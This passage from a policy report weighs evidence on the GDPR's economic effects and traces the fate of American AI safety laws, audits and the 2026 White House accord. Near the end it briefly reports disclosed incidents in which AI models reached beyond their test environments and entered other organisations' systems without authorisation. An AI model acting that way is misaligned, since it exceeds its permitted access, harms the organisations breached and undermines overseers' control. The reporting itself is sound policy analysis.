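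The timing supports Kollnig and Binns. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, and another half a million by the end of April. A further 750,000 disappeared between 19 May and October. Nearly half of the decline had happened by the end of April, whereas Janßen and colleagues' theory predicts that existing apps would leave only when the law took effect. Their data were quarterly, so they could not separate April from June.

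Apple's store had no similar collapse. It shrank by about a tenth after the law began to apply, but it had also shrunk by 8 per cent before. Apple charges developers $99 a year, which regularly clears out abandoned apps, while Google charges $25 once. This makes Apple an imperfect test, because its fee may already have removed most of the marginal apps that the GDPR would otherwise have driven out.

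Janßen and colleagues could not find an unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the year after the GDPR began to apply, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers left the store. The share ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent for developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The researchers infer that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would have produced the same result. Apps that disappeared from the German store also disappeared from stores outside the EU, where a developer worried only about the GDPR could have kept them available.

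Kollnig and Binns have no count of Google's removals, and they acknowledge that only Google could supply one. The Android requirement may also explain less than they suggest, because the headline of a news report they cite refers to new and updated apps, not old ones. They do not deny that the GDPR made some apps unviable.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google because it happened at Apple too. About 200,000 apps a quarter entered each store until mid-2017, and about half as many did by late 2018. Developers who knew the law was coming would have cut back in advance, and they appear to have done so, but a maturing market could also have caused the decline. A legislator can therefore cite the study as evidence that the GDPR discouraged new apps, but it is much weaker evidence that the law eliminated a third of existing ones.

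### What the missing apps were worth

Losing new apps matters little if they would all have failed. Suppose developers plan to launch 100 apps, of which ten would become popular. If nobody can predict which ten, cutting the launches to 53 leaves about five popular apps. If developers can predict perfectly, they drop the 47 least popular and all ten popular apps still launch.

The data were closer to the first case. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent, and their share of usage by 45.3 per cent. But the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by only 40 per cent, so developers apparently had some idea of which apps would succeed.

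Janßen and colleagues then estimated how readily users replace one app with another. They took the apps available in mid-2017, deleted 47.2 per cent at random and calculated the loss of consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay. Over 500 repetitions, the average loss was 32 per cent, or $28.74 a year for each Android user. They also tried other assumptions but gave only percentages for them, so the remaining dollar figures in the table are calculated from those percentages in the same way.

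| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus | Loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot predict success, and apps fall by 47.2 per cent | 32% | $28.74 |
| Developers cannot predict success, and apps fall by a third | About 20% | About $18 |
| Developers can partly predict success | 17.5% | About $16 |
| Users can replace one app with another much more easily | About 13% | About $12 |

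A gain in privacy partly offsets these losses. The average app asked for 1.42 sensitive permissions before the law and 1.32 afterwards. People reportedly use about 45 apps, and earlier studies valued each permission avoided at $0.25 to $2.50 a year, so the gain is worth $1.13 to $11.25 per user per year. The loss is larger than the gain in every row, but only slightly larger in the last.

This comparison is fragile for several reasons. Every row rests on the assumption that the GDPR caused the whole fall in the number of apps. The researchers put little weight on their dollar figures because they had no reliable way to estimate how users respond to prices. The loss is also a long-run forecast, and would occur only after newer, smaller groups of apps had replaced those launched before the law. On the benefit side, the privacy estimate counts only permissions and gives no value to the right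 to have data erased or to be told about a breach.

The store may also have had too many apps before the law, if developers spent more on the least useful ones than users gained from them. By the study's calculation, it had too many if the real consumer surplus at that time was less than 28 per cent of the estimate.

### Websites dropped suppliers but kept Google

Many websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, measure audiences, host videos or add social media buttons, which usually means sending the vendors personal data about visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France. A week after the GDPR began to apply, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from about 14.5 to 12.4, or roughly 15 per cent. Most of the fall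 came within two days of the deadline. The final version of the study (2023) gives the same estimate.

The remaining business was more concentrated. Regulators measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. For example, the index is 2,500 when four companies have 25 per cent each, and 2,800 when one has 40 per cent and the other three have 20 per cent each. In the week after the law began to apply, the index rose by 17 per cent among all vendors and by 25 per cent among advertising vendors. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Concentration fell slightly among vendors other than Google and Facebook.

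*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), a second study, found a much smaller percentage change. It tracked more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law applied and six months after. Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent. Google gained 1.4 points in audience measurement and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video and audio players.

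| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent location of the visitor | France | California |
| Treatment of Google's services | Apparently separate | Combined |
| Index before the law applied | 146 | 951 |
| Rise in points | 25 | 16 |
| Rise in per cent | 17 | 1.7 |

The two studies' concentration indexes start at different levels because the studies count Google differently. A company with 30 per cent of a market adds 900 points by itself, so an index of 146 is possible only if Google's services are counted as separate vendors. The indexes rise by a similar number of points, but because they start at different levels, a speaker could truthfully quote a rise of either 17 per cent or 1.7 per cent. Both studies count connections between websites and vendors rather than revenue, so neither measures how much money moved to Google.

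To check whether the GDPR caused the change, Peukert and colleagues also looked at piracy websites, which operate in a legal grey area and have little reason to obey privacy law. These sites did not significantly change their use of vendors, but ordinary sites did, including sites that the GDPR does not cover because both they and their audiences are outside the EU.

By the end of 2018, the average website used as many vendors as before the GDPR, and market concentration had returned to its earlier level. Advertising was the main exception, with 6 per cent fewer vendors per site and 6 per cent higher concentration. Johnson and colleagues caution that vendor use had been growing before the law, so websites could still have been using fewer vendors than they would have without it. They also cite research that found no effect on the connections between the networks that make up the internet.

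Some companies gained from the law. Websites' use of privacy compliance vendors more than doubled, but only from about two vendors for every hundred websites to nearly four. Three of the five companies that gained the most market share in Peukert and colleagues' data specialised in consent or data security. Janßen and colleagues mention studies in which the customers who still agreed to share their data became more valuable, which made up for there being fewer of them.

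### The cost of data and the cost of everything

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, estimate that the GDPR led EU companies to store 26 per cent less data and do 15 per cent less processing than they otherwise would have. They compared EU companies with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a global cloud computing provider. The estimates are the same in a February 2026 revision.

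*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* finds that these cuts match those that a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data would have caused. Total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, because most companies spend little on data. A 20 per cent rise adds 0.2 per cent to the total costs of a company that spends 1 per cent of its budget on data, but it would add 5 per cent for an AI developer that spent a quarter of its budget on data. The average increase is therefore reassuring about the economy as a whole but a poor guide to the effect on AI companies.

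Because the records come from one provider, a company that moved files to its own computers would appear to have cut its storage. American companies are also an imperfect comparison group, as in the venture studies.

Computing's *Regulation has made EU firms less data-hungry* reported much higher compliance costs, from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies to $70 million for large ones. It also said the GDPR covered more than 20 million firms. If each had paid $1.7 million, the total would have been more than $34 trillion, well above the EU's annual output. A former member of the European Parliament, writing on the blog Silicon Continent, puts the low end at $1.3 million and attributes the range to surveys. Either low-end figure may describe companies with large compliance programmes, but neither can describe a typical small firm.

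### Profits at small and large companies

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compares companies that depended heavily on European customers with companies that depended on them less, before and after the GDPR applied. Its replication package of data and code covers 31 countries and 22 industries. Technology companies' sales did not fall, but their profits fell by 2.1 per cent, probably because they spent more, including on wages. Citi, the American bank, helped fund the research.

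Their earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), contained much larger estimates. Profits fell by 8 per cent across all the companies in the sample and by almost twice as much at small technology companies. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected. Tech Monitor reported a fall of about 12 per cent for small information-technology companies and 4.6 per cent for large ones. Frey told the publication that the law had benefited bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones. The draft's average covers all companies and the published figure covers only technology companies, so they are not directly comparable. Even so, the estimates changed so much between versions that they are better evidence that profits fell than of how much they fell.

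The published figure also agrees better with the cloud-computing study. A company with sales of €100 million and costs of €90 million makes a profit of €10 million. If its costs rise by 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, it loses between €90,000 and €450,000, or 0.9 to 4.5 per cent of its profit. The published loss of 2.1 per cent falls within that range, and the draft's 8 per cent is above it. This is only a rough check, because profit margins vary and the cloud study leaves out expenses such as legal advice.

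### Which inventions companies pursued

Companies exposed to the GDPR applied for more patents in related fields. *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, Frey and Presidente's summary on VoxEU, gives examples such as a system for managing customers' consent and a way to honour erasure requests in blockchain records. These are real inventions, but a company that assigns engineers to consent software has fewer for other work.

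That trade-off may explain another finding. Blind, Niebel and Rammer compared German companies that reported being affected by the GDPR with companies that did not. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, summarise the result as a shift from radical to incremental innovation, meaning that companies improved existing products more and brought out fewer substantially new ones. The German data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether the shift lasted. Companies that struggled with the law may also have been more likely to report being affected.

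Yoon and colleagues counted AI patents by country and found that, after the EU announced the GDPR, countries under the law produced fewer than other countries did. This is the most direct evidence for the claim that European privacy law held back AI. But AI patenting may have boomed in some of the other countries for reasons unrelated to privacy, which would make the GDPR's effect look larger than it was.

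Patents are also a poor guide to AI start-ups, since a young company may never file one while a large company may file hundreds. There seems to be no causal estimate of the GDPR's effect on AI start-ups. A witness who claims that the law prevented a European OpenAI therefore goes beyond the research, even if the mechanism is plausible.

### What people gained

The GDPR was meant to protect people's data, so its costs alone cannot show whether it was worthwhile. About half of new apps requested at least one sensitive permission before the law, and about 44 per cent did afterwards. When Janßen and colleagues gave popular apps more weight, the fall was larger, from 57 to 47 per cent. Some of the improvement continued an earlier trend.

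Websites reduced their use of third-party cookies, small files that let outside companies recognise a visitor, and the reduction lasted through the six months Peukert and colleagues observed. Vendors also became more open about what data they collected and how long they kept it. The 26 per cent fall in data storage, usually cited as a drawback, is partly a benefit because data a company does not keep cannot leak.

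Companies themselves reported some advantages. For *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021), Buckley, Caulfield and Becker interviewed 14 executives at six companies in Britain and Ireland. They said the threat of fines had made their companies more careful, and compliance had led to better security and cleaner customer databases. They also complained of higher costs, unclear rules and former employees who demanded copies of their data in retaliation. Small businesses found the law overwhelming. Six companies cannot represent European business, but the interviews show how the same rule can both burden a company and improve how it operates.

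Other evidence suggests that the protection was weaker in practice than in the text of the law. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that most websites that asked for consent made accepting easier than refusing, and that some loaded cookies before the visitor had answered. A 2019 EU survey, which Buckley and colleagues cite, found that only 13 per cent of respondents read privacy statements in full.

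When a rule restricts one use of data, companies can also turn to another. PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds* describes a July 2026 paper by Reinhold Kesler, one of the economists behind the app study. He followed 580,000 apps for four years after Apple began requiring permission to track users across apps. Developers did not switch to charging users, and they collected more data than before. Apple's rule differs from the GDPR, and a privacy law can restrict data collection more broadly, but the result is a reason not to assume that every consent prompt improves privacy.

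Economists have measured the GDPR's costs better than its benefits. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed research on EU data protection from 1995 to March 2022 and found it scattered and little used in evaluations of the law. The European Commission, for example, in 2020 based its claim of success on surveys of public awareness and counts of regulators' actions, neither of which shows whether people suffered less from misuse of their data.

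### Which features did the harm

Fixed compliance costs, which take a larger share of a small company's income, probably did some of the harm. In the survey of German app developers, 85 per cent named administrative burdens as a challenge. An AI law can largely avoid this problem by covering only frontier developers or by requiring less of small companies. The Silicon Continent post recommends lighter duties for start-ups and protected space for them to experiment. However, a size threshold gives a company just below it a reason not to grow.

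Legal uncertainty did separate damage. Under the GDPR a website can share responsibility for what its vendors do with visitors' data, and during the first months nobody knew how regulators would calculate fines. A website owner who could not inspect a vendor's systems had good reason to drop that vendor or choose a well-known one, which helps to explain Google's gain. An AI law could have the same effect if it made small companies liable for faults in the models they buy, because they would probably then buy from the largest developer. Legislators can reduce this risk by making developers responsible for testing, since developers are able to do it, and by publishing guidance before the deadline.

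Consent rules do not seem to have caused the increase in concentration among vendors, although they are often suspected. Concentration rose by 19.8 per cent among websites that used a consent tool and by 16.5 per cent among those that did not. Website owners chose their vendors before visitors had much say.

Enforcement was uneven. In a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked enough staff, money or technical resources. Johnson and colleagues date the first penalties on websites for how they handled cookies to December 2020, when France's authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Weak enforcement may have helped websites recover by the end of 2018, but it reduced the benefit to visitors and left careful companies at a disadvantage. A single national regulator with enough staff would avoid the differences between countries, though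 it could still be slow.

The size of the fines may have led some companies to do more than the law intended. Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than websites with a large share or none. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a large penalty over a small part of its business. Tying fines to domestic revenue would reduce that risk, but it would also give foreign companies less reason to comply.

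Better drafting cannot remove every cost to companies, because some costs come from the protection itself. The data limits that Draghi criticised for hampering AI training also protect people. An American privacy law with similar limits would hamper training in a similar way, but a duty to test AI models or report incidents would not. The Silicon Continent post describes a small Spanish company whose database of business contacts shrank from 300,000 to 15,000 when the law required explicit consent. The company lost 95 per cent of its potential customers, but the 285,000 businesses removed had never agreed to be listed.

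## Which American safeguards survived and why

By December 2026, California and New York had laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. No American law let a regulator block a model's release until it passed a test, and the largest companies' promises of outside audits were voluntary.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of six state bills with European and voluntary rules, describes the same pattern among the states. The strictest bills failed, and milder ones that resemble what large companies already do became law.

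| Safeguard | Main proposals | What became of it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing before release | Senate hearings in 2023 | Dropped | Companies may choose to give government testers early access |
| Outside audits | Bills in California, New York and Illinois | Dropped in the first two, kept in Illinois's | Six companies have promised to hire auditors |
| Safety plans and incident reports | California's SB 1047 | Enacted in narrower form | Law in California and New York |
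| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047 and its successors | Enacted in California, dropped in New York | Law in California, and part of a federal draft |
| Liability | SB 1047 | No federal AI rule | Ordinary product-liability law still applies |
| Child and deepfake protections | State and federal bills | Enacted in part | Federal ban on publishing intimate images without consent; chatbot bills proposed |
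| State authority | Ten-year ban on enforcing state laws | The Senate removed the ban | States keep their powers, under threat of federal lawsuits |

Four checks help show whether a comparison with China or Europe explains one of these results. The comparison should have come before the decision, and legislators should have cut only the clause it was used against. The people who decided should have given it as a reason, and no rival explanation, such as lobbying, should fit equally well. A comparison could pass all four checks without having affected the decision, because politicians choose reasons that suit their audience and do much of their bargaining in private. A governor who never mentions China may also have worried about it.

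### California's veto and the bill that followed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (calculations) to train and cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to have a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely (often called a kill switch), and report incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check who their customers were. The bill would also have put duties on auditors and extended whistleblower protection to contractors.

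Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He then commissioned a report on frontier AI, which appeared in June 2025 and favoured transparency, testing by outside experts and protection for whistleblowers.

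Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and companies must tell them about this protection. It does not require a kill switch or impose duties on companies that rent out computing power. Legislators added a requirement to use an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before they passed the bill, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used one. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. CSIS gives its start as January 2027, which is the date for New York's law.

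Newsom's stated objection, that the first bill covered too few models, does not explain the difference between the two bills. If it did, the second bill should have covered more models, but it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version of the second bill would have addressed his objection by having the attorney general propose new legislation if smaller developers became dangerous, but legislators dropped that clause. The main change was that the second bill required much less of companies.

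Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 named neither China nor Europe. Newsom did warn about holding back innovation, which is one premise of the race claim, but that concern need not involve China. He could have worried about losing companies to other states, since a company can move from California to Texas much more easily than from the United States to China. OpenAI had told Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

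SB 1047 included compulsory shutdown powers and duties on companies that supply computing power. EU legislators never considered either measure, so opponents could not fairly call the bill a copy of European law. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Industry opposition explains the cuts better than comparisons with China or Europe do. The kill switch and the duties on computing providers, both of which were cut, went well beyond normal practice, and CSIS lists the kill switch among the bill's most controversial provisions. The safety plan, which several developers were already writing for themselves, survived. The public documents cannot rule out that company representatives raised China privately with Newsom's staff.

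### How large a developer has to be

The remaining duties became law partly because their size thresholds exempt almost every company, including the small firms that the European warning is about.

| Rule | Computing power used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost of at least $100 million |
| SB 53 and New York's law as signed | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |
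| Michigan's HB 4668, a bill | None | More than $5 million on the model and $100 million on all models in a year |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million for any duty, $500 million for the fullest |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | At least 10^25 | None |

Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models would cover them but California's would not. The actual numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used for their newest models.

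The Chinese company DeepSeek appears to have made bills in New York and Michigan broader. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, reportedly cost about $6 million to train. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models, which learn from the output of another model, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks that DeepSeek probably prompted that clause and that Michigan's $5 million threshold had the same purpose.

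New York legislators later removed the distillation clause, although a comparison with China had supported the wider coverage it provided. CSIS suggests they realised that developers might find other ways to build small, powerful models, which the clause would miss. Without the clause, a law written to prevent catastrophes would not cover cheap models, whether Chinese or American.

The federal draft creates another gap, for new laboratories without revenue. If a laboratory raised $2 billion, trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and sold nothing, California would treat it as a frontier developer with basic duties. The federal draft would not cover it until a year after it and its affiliates had passed $50 million in combined revenue.

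### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with its sponsors. The changes removed the original bill's requirement for outside audits and its protections for whistleblowers. CSIS attributes the loss of the audits to fierce opposition. The signed law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

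Fear of losing to China does not easily explain why New York dropped whistleblower protection, which costs a law-abiding company almost nothing. The clause may have looked unnecessary because the state's general labour law already protects many employees who report dangers to the public. Its removal shows that safeguards can disappear during bargaining even when they would not slow anyone down.

The Illinois legislature kept mandatory outside audits in SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. Two comparisons disagree about the bill's deadline for reporting incidents. CSIS gives 15 days, as in California, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives 72 hours, as in New York. Michigan's bill also requires audits but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents, while a Massachusetts bill makes audits optional. Virginia considered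 licensing auditors but in 2026 settled for a study of the idea.

Colorado retreated on a different kind of law, its 2024 act on AI in decisions such as hiring. Sean Heather had likened the act's impact assessments to EU requirements. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, which gave members another session to renegotiate it.

The European warning may have influenced that decision, because Governor Jared Polis had worried about the law's effect on technology companies since he signed it. But legislators could not have been following the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties, which came a year later. They also had domestic reasons to wait, including complaints from Colorado companies about the cost.

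### The ban that lost 99 to 1

Supporters of the ban on state AI laws often invoked the race with China, but the ban failed. The House passed it by one vote in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband money to meet the rules for budget bills, and supporters shortened it from ten years to five. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

That count exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, collapsed. Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by going on record against state laws that protect children. The vote shows that the ban lacked a majority, but not that 99 senators rejected the argument about China.

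Blackburn gave a domestic explanation, saying that the compromise would still let technology companies exploit children, performers and conservatives before Congress had passed its own protections. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and a law against imitating artists' voices with AI. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the ban because they wanted to keep their power to legislate.

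The race claim doesn't explain the final result, because the Senate did the opposite of what the claim's supporters wanted. It might explain why the ban passed the House, but that vote was on an entire budget bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the ban most fully in committee, had based his case on what it would cost start-ups to follow many state laws.

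The deaths of children who had used chatbots probably mattered more to later decisions than to this one. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but parents first testified to the Senate about such deaths in September 2025, two months after the vote. Public opinion can help explain why the ban was unpopular but not why it failed when it did, because majorities favoured stricter AI rules in both 2025 and 2026, even when pollsters mentioned China.

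Supporters of a block on state AI laws tried again that winter. At President Trump's urging, they sought to add it to the annual defence bill, but Republicans dropped it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Some Republicans wanted states to keep the power to protect children and prevent fraud. The same report described plans by Leading the Future, a campaign group, to spend many millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who wrote RAISE and was running for Congress. The spending is evidence of pressure on legislators, but it came after the New York legislature had passed the act.

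Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on judges and on how much states need the money. Hochul signed RAISE days after the order.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a narrower form of preemption. It wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

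The new proposal exempted some of the laws that Blackburn and the governors had wanted to protect. Officials changed the clauses that had drawn objections over child protection and states' rights, which is better evidence than the Senate count that these concerns affected the outcome. The AI race remained an argument for leaving the rules on building models to Washington.

### Children's protections and lawsuits

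The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, passed easily in 2025. Chatbot rules have made slower progress. The Future of Privacy Forum lists five major federal bills on chatbots, several meant to protect minors. None would stop a developer from training a more capable model, although a rule on how chatbots speak to children could require changes to training.

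Liability has survived mainly because legislators left existing law alone. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue over certain harms, but the governor vetoed it. Families could still sue under ordinary product-liability law, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one such suit, against Character.AI, go ahead.

Witnesses could also use the argument about racing China against product-liability lawsuits, since damages and legal fees cost developers money. But Congress would have to pass a new law to stop these lawsuits, and the delays that kill most proposed safeguards also protect existing rules. The June 2026 federal draft would preserve product-liability claims, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors.

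### Mythos and the voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. White House officials then considered government review of the most capable models before release, for the first time in Trump's second term. Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

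The order that Trump signed in June created only a voluntary system, in which companies may give the government access to models before release so that officials can look for security risks. CAISI, the government's testing body, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that spring, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June the government also used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. That measure was compulsory, but it required no safety test.

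The race claim may have helped to keep the review voluntary. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote the week before that excessive regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation and that winning the AI race meant clearing away bureaucratic hurdles. The timing is consistent with this, but the hurdles he named came from state legislatures and "woke" politicians in Washington, so he was not targeting the review that Hassett had described.

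Legal limits may also explain why testing was not compulsory. A president has limited power to make private companies submit products for approval unless Congress has authorised it, and a compulsory order would have invited a lawsuit. Several large developers had also already agreed to testing, which made a requirement seem less urgent.

The public could not judge how strict the voluntary review was because the framework was confidential. In September a coalition of advocacy groups objected to the confidentiality and asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, legislators cannot tell whether the review delays a model by a day or a month, and the race claim depends on the length of that delay.

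### The Great American AI Act

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. A year earlier, he had defended the ban on state laws, and she had praised Europe for acting. Their draft combined federal safeguards with preemption of state laws.

The draft would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. Developers would have to report critical incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk. Employees would be protected from retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law, but companies would not have to offer the anonymous internal channel that California and Illinois require. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from an appropriation of $15 million.

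The audit clause went further than any state's. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by CAISI. Auditors would see unredacted documents, check whether the developer had complied, and judge whether its precautions were adequate. CAISI could order extra audits after a serious incident. The government would license the auditors, not the models as Altman had proposed in 2023.

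Auditors would apply a cost-benefit test. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion. The precautions would be adequate if the model's expected benefits were worth more than that. The definition does not specify which benefits count. A developer could argue that staying ahead of China is one of them, and auditors would then have to weigh an argument made in legislative hearings.

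The draft would also have CAISI assess how foreign competitors' AI standards and security practices differ from American ones. Members of Congress could then compare a witness's claim that only American developers face rules with an official account of Chinese rules.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this might still be weaker than the state laws. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeated violation, and their laws do not clearly limit a developer to one violation a day.

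In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how companies deploy and sell AI, and state attorneys general could help to enforce the federal rules. Trahan's office listed California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on labelling AI-generated content among the laws that the draft would override. It described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that national rules would replace them. If a state law affected both development and use, courts would have to decide where one ended and the other began.

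Both the federal rules and the ban on state ones drew criticism. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the plan the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

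On 23 July, Obernolte moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its co-sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced the bill's audits and transparency reports to the June draft. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One measure then before Congress would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

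### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first is internal monitoring for dangerous capabilities, including checks that models do not break into other computer systems. An internal team then tests whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator does the same, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

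The accord imposed no new legal duty. Its text says governments may eventually turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nobody had set a date for the auditors to finish. The Great American AI Act draft would have required audits every six months and fined companies that did not comply.

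### Why audits returned in 2026

Legislators removed an audit requirement from two bills in 2025, and politicians in both parties then revived it. Support for audits grew as China narrowed the American lead, which suggests that fear of losing to China did not decide whether the requirement survived. In July 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which included an audit requirement, a week after the Chinese model Kimi K3 cast doubt on estimates of the size of that lead.

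Obernolte even cited American leadership as a reason for the bill. He said it would protect people from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In 2025, supporters of preemption had used similar language to argue against state safeguards. Because American leadership can be used to justify both positions, it does not explain why audits failed in one year and returned in the next.

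The alarm over Mythos fits the order of events better, because it came in April, after California and New York had cut their audit clauses and before the federal draft and the accord. CSIS reports that the administration's concern about frontier safety rose significantly after the model's restricted release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed later incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The accord's wording about models that hack or access systems in unintended ways closely matches those disclosures.

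Mythos cannot be the whole explanation, because legislators in California, New York and Michigan had already proposed audit clauses in 2025. Obernolte and Trahan's draft also covers school curricula, layoffs and data centre cooling, so they had probably begun work on it before April. The alarm may have made it easier to keep an existing idea.

Political bargaining could have produced the same result without Mythos. Obernolte wanted to override state laws and needed Democratic votes, and Trahan could ask for audits in exchange. Companies also had a reason to accept one national audit rule if it spared them several state ones. This trade would make sense even if neither sponsor had changed their mind about China.

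Comparisons with China may do more to explain why the accord was voluntary. Since 2025, the administration had presented its opposition to burdensome AI rules as part of winning the AI race, and it kept that position after Mythos, even while asking companies for more testing. The voluntary accord is consistent with that position, but this doesn't show that the position led to it. Trump told reporters the reason was that companies should police themselves.

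## Comparisons in European and other parliaments

When American legislators argue about AI rules, they usually cite China as a rival and Europe as a warning. Members of the European Parliament see both the United States and China as rivals, and have to decide whether to change the AI law that Americans warn about. Politicians in Canada, Britain and Australia, which have smaller markets, have argued about which of the larger powers to follow.

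### The simplification package

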